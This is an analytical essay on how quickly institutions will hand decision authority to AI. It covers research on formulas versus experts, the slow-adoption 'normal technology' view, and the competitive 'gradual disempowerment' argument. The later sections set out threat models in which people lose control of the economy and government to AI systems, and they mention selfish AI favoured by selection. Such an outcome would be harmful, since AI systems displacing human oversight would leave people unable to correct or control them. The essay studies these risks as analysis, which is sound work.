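# Forecasting how quickly decision authority will be handed to AI systems

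## What it means to hand over a decision, and why formulas beat experts

Decision authority is the power to make a decision that takes effect, such as releasing a prisoner, refusing a loan, admitting a student or starting a treatment. People, alone or in committees, have held nearly all of this authority. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now make recommendations in many of the same cases, and how quickly they will be given the authority to decide them is an open question.

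Long before modern AI, researchers were comparing experts with simple statistical formulas. Since the 1920s they have tested which better predicts who will break parole, do well at college or recover from a mental illness, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. Yet when Grove and Meehl (1996) reviewed 66 years of such results in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, most professionals were still making these predictions in their heads. If accuracy alone determined who or what gets decision authority, much of it should have passed to formulas by 1960, since they needed only pencil and paper.

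Paul Meehl, the Minnesota psychologist at the centre of this research, offered several explanations for the resistance to formulas. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces his 1986 list, which includes ignorance of the research, fear of unemployment, professional self-image and the feeling that an equation treats a person as an object. Hardly any of these reasons concern whether the formulas work. Whether Meehl was right depends partly on exactly what the formulas did better than experts, and partly on what it would mean for an institution to hand over a decision.

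### Authority on paper and authority in practice

In 1997 the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide under law, contract or an organisation's rules, from real authority, actual control over the outcome. *Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) applies this distinction to the commercial AI systems that companies buy for decision support. Real authority goes to whoever controls information and initiative, so a system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire it while managers keep the sign-off. A manager who picks among three options never considers a fourth that the system left out. Park adds that the vendor's training choices limit which recommendations the system will make. Some of the real authority may therefore sit outside the organisation.

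People can hand over a decision without involving a computer. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes how Pennsylvania decided parole in the late 1970s. A recommendation from prison staff went to a case analyst, then to an interviewer (sometimes a board member, sometimes a hearing examiner), and finally to the parole board, which made the decision. The board departed from the interviewer's recommendation in only one of 743 cases. The board held the formal authority, but the interviewers seem to have held most of the real authority. The figure can't quite prove this, because a board that read every file and applied the same criteria would also have agreed nearly every time. To tell deference from agreement, we would need to know what the board did when a recommendation was bad.

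Formal arrangements also vary in degree, and most fall into one of three grades. A system is consulted when its output is one input among others. Its output is a default when it stands unless a person decides to depart from it (an override). Its output is binding when it takes effect without a person deciding the case.

Graduate admissions in psychology at the University of Oregon can illustrate this scale, since the department moved some way along it. Suppose the department computes a score for each applicant from grades and test results. If the committee reads the score alongside the letters and makes up its own mind, it is consulting the score. If the department rejects everyone below a certain line unless a committee member pulls out the file and argues for the applicant, the score is a default. If it rejects them without anyone opening the file, the score is binding.

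Oregon chose the last of these for its lowest-scoring applicants. Robyn Dawes, who taught there, had found that a formula could have screened out 55% of the applicants the committee rejected without excluding any it accepted. The department adopted a cut-off, and the committee continued to choose among applicants above it as before. The department later published a revised formula, told low scorers not to waste their time applying, and gave everyone else the odds of admission at their score.

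So the same score was binding for some applicants and only consulted for others. A grade of delegation applies to a class of cases, and an institution can hand over its easy cases long before it considers handing over the rest. The grades also describe only the formal arrangement. In practice, a default that nobody overrides is binding, and so is a consulted score that everybody follows.

### The question Meehl asked

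Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) compares two ways of combining information. In holistic judgement, which Meehl called the "clinical" method, a person combines the facts of a case in their head. Mechanical prediction combines them by a fixed rule, so that any two clerks who apply it get the same answer. The rule may be a regression equation, a table of past rates or a plain count of favourable facts. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, Recht (2025) restates the question: given a small set of possible outcomes and a fixed collection of data, which method predicts more accurately?

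To make the comparison fair, Meehl required that the expert and the formula have the same information, and that the formula be tested on cases that weren't used to derive it. A formula tuned to one group of people will fit chance patterns in that group, so it will look more accurate there than it is.

The condition about equal information concerns how the facts are combined, whatever their source, so experts may supply the inputs. Grove and Meehl describe a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia in which the formula added up 30 ratings from case histories and psychiatric examinations. Some ratings required interpretation, such as whether the patient had an "anal-erotic" or "oral-erotic" character. The resulting scale identified 90% of the patients who went into remission, compared with 52% for the psychiatric staff judging at a case conference.

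Researchers often broke the condition that the expert and the formula get the same information, nearly always in the expert's favour. The expert would see everything in the formula plus an interview or a physical examination. If the formula still wins, the evidence for it is stronger, but if the expert wins, the reason could be better judgement or the extra information. Dawes and colleagues discuss an intensive care specialist who had examined the patients and predicted their survival better than a scoring system called APACHE-II. The next version, APACHE-III, then outperformed that kind of judgement.

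### Why a crude count does so well

Suppose a department records four yes-or-no facts about each applicant and gives one point for each yes. This is a unit-weighted score, because every fact counts the same. For comparison, the last column uses weights of 4, 3, 3 and 2, which we assume are the best possible.

| Applicant | Good grades | Good test score | Research experience | Strong letter | Count | Weighted total |
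|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Both columns put the three applicants in the same order, and the two methods would also largely agree across a large pool. If the four facts were equally common and unrelated, the count and the weighted total would correlate at about 0.97, even though the heaviest weight is twice the lightest. The correlation would be even higher with real predictors, because they tend to go together (people with good grades tend to have good test scores). According to Dawes and colleagues, the exact weights in such formulas matter little as long as every factor points in the right direction. They still matter somewhat, as Grove and Meehl found that properly weighted equations did best against experts and plain sums did less well.

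Now suppose the department admits everyone with a count of three or more, and this rule is right for 70 applicants in 100. An expert knows the same rule but applies it by feel. Fatigue, the order of the files or a vivid sentence in a letter leads the expert to depart from it, more or less at random, in 20 of the 100 cases. In the other 80 cases, the expert is right 56 times. In the 20 departures, the rule would have been right 14 times, so the expert is right only 6 times. The expert is therefore right 62 times in total, eight fewer than the rule, despite knowing everything in it.

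Real experts presumably have reasons for departing from the rule, and those reasons might be good. Psychologists have tested this by splitting expert judgements statistically into three parts: a random part, a part that a weighted sum of the inputs reproduces, and a consistent remainder, which should contain any intuition about unusual combinations of inputs. In the research that Dawes and colleagues review, only the weighted-sum part correlated with what later happened.

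Experts are still useful because they can identify what matters, even when they combine it badly. In a 1972 study, pathologists rated biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine features and gave an overall verdict on severity. The verdicts bore almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the pathologists' own nine ratings modestly predicted survival.

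### The broken leg

Meehl himself supplied the standard exception to these results. In his example, a table gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema on a Friday, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg would be right to ignore the table.

Meehl accepted that people notice such things, but he proposed checking how often an expert has been right when claiming that a case is different, and following the table if the expert's record is worse. In the admissions example, there are only two possible outcomes, so each departure from the rule either corrects a wrong answer or spoils a right one. Overriding therefore helps only if the rule is wrong in more than half of the cases the expert picks out. If the rule is right 70% of the time overall, the expert has to be good at spotting the cases it gets wrong. A broken leg easily justifies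 an override, but a good feeling about someone in an interview probably doesn't.

In the few direct tests, overriding a formula has tended to reduce accuracy. In a study Meehl reported in 1954, counsellors who already knew a formula's predictions of college freshmen's grades tended to forecast those grades less accurately than the formula alone, though the difference was of borderline significance. Experts who were given a simple rule for telling neurosis from psychosis on a personality test, and were free to improve on it, were less accurate than the rule. In a similar experiment on baseball awards, people with expert knowledge did worse than people without it, apparently because they used the rule less often. Dawes and colleagues, who collected the last two studies, concede that the research covers few settings.

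Dawes also looked for broken-leg cases at Oregon. He told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants above the cut-off, then secretly added files from below it whenever an applicant seemed to have a strength that grades and scores had missed. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough for a chance of admission, because for each one there was someone above the cut-off with a comparable strength. The test was limited because it compared the formula with the committee's opinion, not with how the rejected applicants would have fared. But the committee's opinion was the relevant comparison for the purpose of saving the committee's time.

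### How large the advantage is

In 1954 Meehl had between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counts. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better, and Grove and Meehl later reclassified the exception as a tie because its statistics were inflated. Meehl cautioned that nearly all the studies predicted one of three outcomes (success in training, return to crime, or recovery from psychosis), that some had tested a formula on the same cases used to derive it, and that little was known about how good the experts were. Some results were also close. In a study of Minnesota freshmen, a clerk's predictions from a two-variable equation correlated at 0.45 with the men's later grades, against 0.35 for counsellors who had interviewed them, while for the women both methods reached about 0.7. Meehl saw no significant difference at the time, but in 1996 he and Grove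 called the men's result significant.

More studies followed, and Dawes, Faust and Meehl presented the case to a general scientific readership in *Science* in 1989. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) gives the largest count, in a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling, of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. In a preview four years earlier, Grove and Meehl reported that 64 studies clearly favoured the formula, 64 were near ties and 8, just under 6%, clearly favoured the experts. "Clearly" meant a gap at least as large as that between 50% and 60% correct. When Grove and colleagues analysed the same studies in other ways, formulas clearly won in 33 to 47% of them and experts in 6 to 16%, so the familiar "under 6%" is the lowest figure for the experts.

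A second meta-analysis, by Ægisdóttir and colleagues in 2006, covered predictions by mental health practitioners. Recht reports that statistical methods did better in 52% of the 48 predictions, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two were comparable in 38%.

The finding that formulas predict better than experts is about as consistent as any in social science, but the typical advantage is modest. Grove and colleagues found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. If experts get 60 cases in 100 right, a formula would get 66, or 70 if the figure means percentage points. In one bankruptcy study, loan officers were 74% accurate in predicting which of 60 firms would fail, and a formula was 82% accurate. Even the best formulas for predicting human outcomes are weak in absolute terms. Dawes and colleagues put their correlations at 0.3 or 0.4, which leaves more than four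 fifths of the variation unexplained.

The experts' training and years of experience made no real difference to the gap between them and the formula. Extra information didn't close it either, although the experts had more than the formula in most of the studies, and they did relatively worse when the data included an interview. Grove and Meehl hoped to find a field where experts reliably win, but the eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common.

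A formula is also cheap to run once it exists, so Grove and Meehl count a tie in accuracy as a win for the formula. I think these savings may affect how quickly institutions hand over decisions more than accuracy does, although the literature usually puts accuracy first. About six extra correct answers in a hundred are a weak reason for an institution to quarrel with its own professionals.

### Why the result nearly follows from the terms

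Recht argues that nobody should find the pattern surprising, because the rules of the contest all but decide the winner. The argument takes a few lines of algebra. Write x for the recorded facts about a person, y for the outcome (1 if it happens, 0 if not) and p for the predicted probability. Give each prediction a penalty of (p − y)², a standard measure known as the Brier score, and judge each forecaster by the average penalty. Under Meehl's rules, people with the same recorded facts must get the same prediction. Now take one such group, and let q be the share of its members for whom the outcome happened. The group's average penalty is

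q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster can't change the second term on the right. The first is smallest when p equals q, so the best possible prediction is the group's own rate. Suppose 80 of every 100 applicants with a count of three finish their degree. A forecast of 0.8 for all of them has an average penalty of 0.16. If an expert gives half of them 0.9 and the other half 0.7, but the two halves finish at the same rate, the average penalty is 0.17. Under other scoring rules too, the best prediction depends only on the group's rate and the rule. Recht calls this metrical determinism, meaning that the choice of scoring rule determines the best procedure.

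The algebra does not fully establish that formulas beat experts in practice. Nobody knows q in advance, so a formula has to estimate it from past cases, and it does well only while new cases resemble the old ones. The proof also assumes that the expert sees nothing beyond x. An expert with additional facts could beat the formula without contradicting the proof. In most of the 136 studies the experts did have such facts, yet they still rarely won. That result is an empirical finding about people and does not follow from the definitions.

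### What "superior" leaves out

The comparison between formulas and experts covers only questions with a short list of answers and information that somebody has turned into data. Meehl thought expertise indispensable for open-ended questions, such as working out what might be wrong with a patient. Recht points out that language models can now process detailed health records, so many more decisions fit Meehl's terms than he could have had in mind in 1954.

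A formula can also give more correct answers overall and still treat a particular person badly, and Recht notes that doctors and judges often weigh benefits that no score records. Formulas become less accurate as populations change, and some medical risk scores stay in use for decades after they have stopped working well. Dawes and colleagues reply that people can update a formula from its errors, whereas clinicians seldom learn what happened to their patients. Both points seem right, so a formula's advantage depends on someone keeping it up to date.

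The evidence also has a gap, because researchers can check a parole prediction only for prisoners whom the board released. Interviewers who were good at spotting the worst risks would therefore get no credit for it. Dawes and colleagues dismiss this objection as an excuse that nobody has backed with data. The Pennsylvania board released about 85% of the prisoners, so the missing group there was small. The objection is stronger for institutions that turn most people away, such as selective employers and universities.

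Finally, turning a prediction into a decision requires a value judgment. A formula can estimate that a prisoner has a one in four chance of failing on parole, but whether that risk is acceptable depends on how one weighs a new crime against another year in prison. At Oregon, the professors who set the cut-off decided the outcome for every applicant near it, including those whose files nobody opened. When a score becomes binding, part of the authority over individual cases passes to whoever sets the cut-off.

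## The view that handover will take decades

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will spread over decades, as earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity and the internet did. They expect AI to become far more capable, but think its effects will still arrive slowly because most of the delays lie outside the models, in testing, law, habits and the way organisations work.

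This view differs from ordinary scepticism about AI because it doesn't assume that progress will stall, so neither a weak model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about it. Interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, and Narayanan and Kapoor called that reaction strange in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

### Three clocks

Narayanan and Kapoor divide what people often call "AI progress" into three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and is the only one of the three that happens mainly in the laboratory. Application (they call it innovation) turns a method into a product for a particular job. Adoption happens when a person or organisation decides to use the product, and widespread adoption may require new procedures, laws and norms.

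Suppose a new model can assess disability claims as well as an experienced officer. A supplier still has to connect it to the agency's records and test it on every kind of claim. The officers have to learn when to trust it, and the agency has to reorganise their work. If the law requires an officer to decide each claim, the legislature has to change the law before the model's output can be binding. If the whole process takes 20 years, including two to invent the model, doubling the speed of invention saves one year.

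The clocks also affect each other, because developers need to see a product fail in real use before they can improve it. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades, because each round of driving put people at risk and developers could expand only gradually. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan discuss a further delay, that people may not want a system tested on them while developers fix its bugs. Decisions about people are more like driving than chess in this respect. For example, a parole board that releases the wrong prisoner may not find out for years.

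*Lab vs. Life*, a commentary whose draft Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed, makes the good counter-argument that AI might adapt itself to the job, whereas firms had to restructure jobs around earlier technologies. A model that could write the connecting software, draft the new procedures and train the staff would speed up all three clocks. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that improving an AI system's design can't remove bottlenecks outside it. That seems right for a statute or a two-year follow-up of released prisoners, but much less so for connecting a model to a database.

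### Old methods for serious decisions

The evidence closest to decision authority is a list of about 50 applications that Narayanan and Kapoor helped compile. Institutions use these applications to predict what individuals will do or what will happen to them, including crime, insurance risk and child maltreatment, and make decisions about them based on the predictions. Most of the applications use regression with a few hand-picked features. More complex methods such as random forests, which combine many decision trees, are rare, and none of the applications uses transformers, the design behind today's language models. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that adoption in these fields lags decades behind invention.

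They think safety is a major reason, because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will fail. Their example is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic, which supplies hospital record systems. The tool looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of the cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In old records that input partly reveals the answer, but on the ward an alarm is useful only before the doctor prescribes anything. Meehl's rule of testing a formula on fresh cases wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because fresh records from the same hospitals also show what doctors had prescribed. Someone reading through a regression with six inputs might well have noticed it.

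Still, the list of 50 is weaker evidence of delay than it looks. Research on unit weights suggests that simple formulas predict human outcomes about as well as elaborate ones, so an agency that sticks with regression may be making a sensible choice. The age of a method also has little to do with how much authority it has. An agency could use a regression from the 1970s to reject applicants without human review, and use the newest language model only to summarise files for a committee.

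Reliability is a better argument for delay. Narayanan (2026) reports in *What will be left for us to work on?* on tests of AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) built on models from three leading companies. Over about 24 months, the agents' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy might always succeed on the same 70% of tasks, or it might fail unpredictably on any task three times in ten. An institution could hand the first agent the cases it always gets right, but it couldn't safely hand any class of cases to the second.

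Narayanan concludes that, for now, an agent can have only two of three properties: being general-purpose, working where the stakes are high, and running without a person. A parole formula is not general-purpose, and a chatbot that helps a lawyer draft a brief does not run without a person.

### Why organisations take so long

Even a reliable system may bring little benefit until the organisation using it changes how it works. Narayanan and Kapoor support this point with the economic historian Paul David's account of electrification. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened the first central generating station, electricity had hardly any visible effect on productivity statistics. Electrification alone did little for efficiency, which gave factory owners a practical reason to hold back. The gains came when they redesigned the whole factory around the production line, which also meant new ways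 of hiring, training and supervising workers.

By analogy, a benefits office that gives each officer an AI recommendation but still has the officer read the whole file saves very little. The large savings come when the office stops assigning an officer to most files. The office then has to decide who answers for mistakes, who hears appeals and what the officers do instead.

Software is a useful test because it has few regulatory barriers and programmers adopted AI quickly. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) divides the work into deciding what to build, executing it and delivering it, and argues that AI shortens only the execution. Narayanan estimates that execution was perhaps a third of the original work. Even if AI did it instantly, a team would work at most one and a half times as fast.

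The same case also shows how fast delegation can be. In a later note, Narayanan says that AI now writes basically all of the code at many companies and teams, which was still a hope or a fear a year earlier. So people will hand over execution within a year or two when they can run the result, check it and undo it, but few decisions about parole or surgery meet those conditions.

### Formulas as the precedent

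Narayanan and Kapoor argue mostly from electricity, computers and the internet. Statistical prediction is a closer precedent for decision authority, and it arguably strengthens their case. A factory owner in 1900 had to buy motors and rebuild the plant to use electricity, whereas a parole board in 1955 needed only a prediction table and a clerk. Expense therefore can't explain much of the delay that followed, and neither can doubts about accuracy, given the studies Meehl had collected. That leaves professional resistance, law, habit and the question of who takes the blame. Modern AI systems face all of these and are also harder to inspect than a table. If institutions took decades to accept a tool that was cheap, easy to inspect and demonstrably better, a forecaster should hesitate to predict that they will hand decisions to AI within five years.

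The precedent is limited, though, because the formulas were only modestly more accurate than experts and replaced only the last step of the work. People still had to gather the facts, and researchers had to derive a new formula for each kind of decision. A language model can read the file itself, and one model can handle many kinds of file. The record therefore shows that institutions will pass up a small improvement for a long time, but it is much weaker evidence of what they do when a tool would save most of their payroll. The argument from competition starts from that difference.

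### Government

Many of the decisions in question belong to governments, which have extra reasons to be slow. Agencies struggle to hire technical staff, and their procurement rules suit neither small suppliers nor products that change every few months. Much of their data is on paper or in old systems that can't exchange it. Security rules keep many commercial products out. An official who tries something new is blamed if it fails and gains little if it works. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of not modernising are plain.

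Advocates of earlier adoption consider slowness in government dangerous, because an agency without AI expertise can't supervise companies that have plenty of it, and democratic institutions may lose influence to groups that move faster. An agency that delays adoption may also have to rush it in a crisis, with less time for testing and less bargaining power with suppliers. Slow adoption so far is therefore poor evidence that adoption will stay slow, since even twenty slow years could end in a sudden handover.

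Narayanan and Kapoor forecast a slow handover, but they don't defend delay for its own sake. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and expect technology to fit them. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast has a large gap, because their 2025 essay explicitly leaves out military AI, and defence accounts for most federal AI contracts in the United States.

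### The objection from chatbots

One objection to this view is that AI has already spread faster than almost any earlier technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. By August 2024, within two years of the first mass-market product, 40% of US adults were using generative AI, whereas personal computers took three years to reach 20%.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the number of people using a product is a poor measure of how much they use it. The same study that found 40% of adults using generative AI put its share of work hours at between 0.5 and 3.5%, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. Trying a free chatbot also costs much less than buying a computer did. Early growth can be misleading too, and Narayanan and Kapoor note that ChatGPT apparently took another year to go from 100 to 200 million users. Almost a year after OpenAI released "thinking" models, which reason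 at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users chose them on any given day. GPT-5 then sharply raised the share of users using such models by switching models automatically. This fits the slow view less well, because a change in the product quickly removed at least one barrier.

These figures are now one to two years old, and heavier use since then could have made them out of date, but the distinction between using AI and giving it authority doesn't depend on them. In an American Medical Association survey that Narayanan and Kapoor discuss, most doctors used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Even if every doctor consulted a chatbot this way for every patient, formal authority over treatment would not change, though real authority might.

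### What the view predicts for 2030 and 2040

Narayanan and Kapoor expected 2027 to look much like 2025, but they decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think people and institutions will choose among very different futures. Readers therefore have to infer predictions about decision authority from the mechanism Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

The mechanism implies that in 2030 AI will still have a mostly advisory role in decisions about liberty, health and employment. Scores would be binding only in narrow classes of cases, usually from purpose-built systems, while general-purpose models would gather facts and draft reasons. Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025) supports part of this. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote it with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and soon far surpasses people. Both sides agreed that AI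 might still be too unreliable for high-assurance settings in 2029, and that industries will hand over tasks fairly gradually until AI can do virtually everything people can do.

By 2040 the transition would be well under way but unfinished, since Narayanan expects economically transformative AI to develop over a couple of decades. Many routine cases might then have no human decision-maker. This follows from the essay, in which Narayanan and Kapoor reject human review of every decision as a general way to control AI. They argue that reviewers tend to approve decisions without scrutiny, or that organizations that review everything tend to lose to less careful competitors. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic shut-offs. People would still control such a system as a whole, but its decisions in individual cases would be binding. Their view is therefore more compatible with a large handover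 than its reputation suggests, as long as the handover is gradual.

The view that handover will take decades is also partly a recommendation. *Lab vs. Life* reduces it to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that no fast path leads to AI general enough to break the historical pattern. The choice is that people will resist the temptation to remove themselves from the loop, and a forecaster can't assume that they will.

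Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if developers build and deploy AI that matches top human experts at virtually everything within a decade of 2025. The three signatories of the joint statement from *AI 2027* had median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for the development of such AI when they signed, so the two camps disagree much more about 2040 than about the next few years. Narayanan said in the dialogue with Cotra that strong transfer from games and simulations to open-ended tasks would also count against the speed limit.

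Neither test measures who makes decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that many readers find their core claim, that a long causal chain separates capability from impact, almost tautological, so it needs a more specific test. The slow view would be wrong about decision authority if, by 2030 and within a few years of the first usable products, several high-stakes fields had changed their rules and let general-purpose AI settle a large share of ordinary cases. This would be true even if productivity statistics had barely moved.

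## The view that competition will force a fast handover

A company that has a person approve every decision must pay that person and wait for them. If its rivals drop that approval step, the company may have to copy them or lose customers, whatever its managers think of AI. This is the main argument for expecting a fast handover. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents it most fully, arguing that people could lose most of their influence over the economy, culture and government through ordinary decisions to adopt AI, even if capabilities never jump suddenly and no AI system tries to seize power.

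Parts of the argument are older. In 2019 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described a slow catastrophe in which machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that evolutionary pressure would tend to favour selfish AI systems. That year, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell described a "production web", in which companies automate to work faster and then prefer to deal with other automated companies because those deals close sooner.

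### From cheap decisions to dependent states

Proponents of this view argue that a firm needs years to train an expert but can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power and run it day and night. Kulveit and colleagues expect such systems to eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supplies and prices. Firms that insist on strict human oversight would then fall behind, and investors would move their money elsewhere. Firms would also stop training people for work they expect to automate, so after some years fewer people would be able to take the decisions back.

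Governments follow for reasons of security and revenue. A state that relies on people for defence and economic planning risks falling behind one that doesn't. Kulveit and colleagues quote a 2024 study of competition between states, which concludes that "what is effective becomes mandatory whether or not it is good for people". As AI produces more of a country's output, the government also depends less on taxing wages, and officials have less reason to protect the role of citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which can give less attention to their citizens.

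"Gradual" here means slower than a sudden takeover. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger thezvi cites an estimate of five to ten years and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. More bluntly than Kulveit and colleagues, thezvi argues that people who want to stay in the loop and tell the AI what to do will lose to those who don't.

This view depends on AI continuing to improve. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption they share. If progress stopped, competition could still force a handover, but only where AI is already good enough.

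### Two firms and one approval step

Suppose two freight brokers, A and B, use the same AI system to arrange shipments. Each shipment takes 12 decisions about carriers, routes and prices, which must be made in sequence, and the AI needs five minutes for each. Broker A lets the AI's decisions take effect immediately, while Broker B has a person approve each one first.

We can take a realistic delay from SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington project that measured how long AI coding agents wait for a person's next message. The median wait was 86 seconds, but one in ten lasted more than about 15 minutes and one in a hundred more than 11 hours. These long waits raise the average to about 40 minutes.

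| Decisions in sequence | A: no approval | B: median wait every time | B: average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 6 minutes | 45 minutes |
| 12 | 1 hour | 1 hour 17 minutes | 9 hours |
| 60 | 5 hours | 6 hours 26 minutes | 45 hours |

If B's staff always answered in 86 seconds, few customers would notice the difference. Occasional long waits cause nearly all the damage. One programmer came back after 31 days, and many others had presumably gone home, so the average wait probably overstates the problem for a firm with a staffed approval desk.

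The relative gap also widens as the AI gets faster. If the AI needs only one minute per decision, A finishes a shipment in 12 minutes, while B still needs more than eight hours at the average wait. B used to take nine times as long as A and now takes 41 times as long, although its staff work as fast as before.

This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a result from computing. Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) applies the law to companies that use AI to develop AI. It cites a report from Anthropic that sessions with its model Claude spend about 80% of their time waiting for human input, so removing the waits would make those sessions up to five times as fast. The same law gives Narayanan's estimate that instant coding would make a software team at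 most one and a half times as fast. Narayanan treats the remaining human work as a limit on what AI can add, whereas Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to automate that work next.

B's wage bill for approvals grows with the number of decisions. If each approval takes a minute of someone's time at $60 an hour, B spends $1 per decision. At 10,000 decisions a day, B needs 21 approvers and spends $10,000 a day that A doesn't.

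Now suppose each firm starts with 1,000 customers, and 3% of B's remaining customers move to A every month. After a year B has 694 customers and A has 1,306. After two years B has 481 and A has 1,519. If B needs 500 customers to cover its fixed costs, it has to close or drop the approval step in month 23. If 6% leave each month, B reaches that point in month 12.

### When the slower firm survives

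So far the example has assumed that approval achieves nothing. Let e be the share of AI decisions with a serious error, L the cost of such an error, and c the share of errors the approver corrects, minus any good decisions the approver spoils. Let w be the wage cost of an approval and d the business lost through delay, both per decision. B does better than A if

e × c × L > w + d.

Suppose the AI makes a serious error in one decision out of 500, each error costs $1,500, and approvers catch half of them. Approval is then worth $1.50 per decision and costs $1 in wages, so B wins as long as delay costs it less than 50 cents per decision. If the AI's error rate halves, approval is worth only 75 cents and B loses even with no delay. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) reaches a related result, that human review is most valuable when a system is almost good enough, because a terrible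 system shouldn't be relied on at all and a perfect one makes no errors to correct.

The weak point in B's case is c. People who were free to override a simple formula tended to do worse than the formula alone, which would make c zero or negative. B would then be paying a person who slows its decisions without improving them, and who may make them worse.

A's case also has weak points. It assumes that customers can switch firms and can see which one does better. A late shipment is obvious within days, but a bad hire may take a year to show, and nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have done. It also assumes that A bears the consequences of its own errors. If other people bear them, A can win while making worse decisions. Finally, if a law requires approval at both firms, both have the same delay and neither loses customers to the other because of it.

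B could also send only one decision in 20 to a person, which would cut the average shipment time from nine hours to 84 minutes. The choice *thezvi* presents between staying in the loop and losing is therefore too stark. Competition gives B a strong reason to hand over its routine decisions, but a much weaker reason to hand over the last few.

### Why the old formulas may be a poor guide

People who hold this view have to explain why institutions ignored better formulas for so long. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, says the two look only at the most cautious adopters, when the most aggressive ones will set the pace. A hospital that wants a sepsis tool has to hold meetings, pay millions, connect the software and train its doctors, while a doctor who wants a chatbot's opinion only has to type the question.

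AI Futures Project cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In the American Medical Association's survey, only 12% sought a chatbot's second opinion on a diagnosis, so the figure for doctors must depend heavily on the question and on who answered. Both studies also measure how many professionals consult AI rather than how many delegate decisions to it.

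A stronger reason to discount the old record is that formulas saved little work, since they neither gathered the facts nor carried out the decision. Suppose a case takes an officer three hours, including ten minutes for the final judgement. A perfect formula would save about 6% of that time, while an AI agent that reads the file, decides and writes the letter might save more than 80%. Few organisations need to fear a rival that saves 6%, but one that saves 80% could put them out of business. The Oregon psychology department fits this explanation, because it made its formula binding in exactly the cases where this spared the committee from reading files.

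The old record also comes largely from institutions with little competition, such as parole boards and state hospitals, which did not lose clients to rivals with better statistical models. Employers do compete, so their record is a better test of whether competition forces a fast handover.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, another reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, objects to their comparison of AI with electricity. It argues that earlier technologies gave people better tools, whereas AI can act on a bare request, and that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and tells us little about the technology. This may be a fair criticism of the word "normal", but it doesn't help the case for a fast handover, because those same institutions would have to hand over the decisions. The essay also allows that Narayanan and Kapoor might be completely right about how slowly AI spreads.

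AI Futures Project also disputes the speed limit that Narayanan and Kapoor infer from self-driving cars. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the two decades that self-driving cars needed may only show that past systems learned inefficiently. This is a good reply for driving but less convincing for parole, where even a very efficient learner has to wait years for results.

### Could people keep the decisions and just take advice?

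Chess is the usual counterexample to the idea that a firm could get most of the benefit of AI by taking its advice and leaving the decisions to people. Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, argued from 1998 until at least 2017 that a person with a computer could beat the strongest computer alone, but according to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the human partner had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that chess is unusual because speed matters so much, and that in many other fields people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. They may be right about that limit, but if nobody can predict better than the AI, a person who has to approve its decisions adds delay without improving them.

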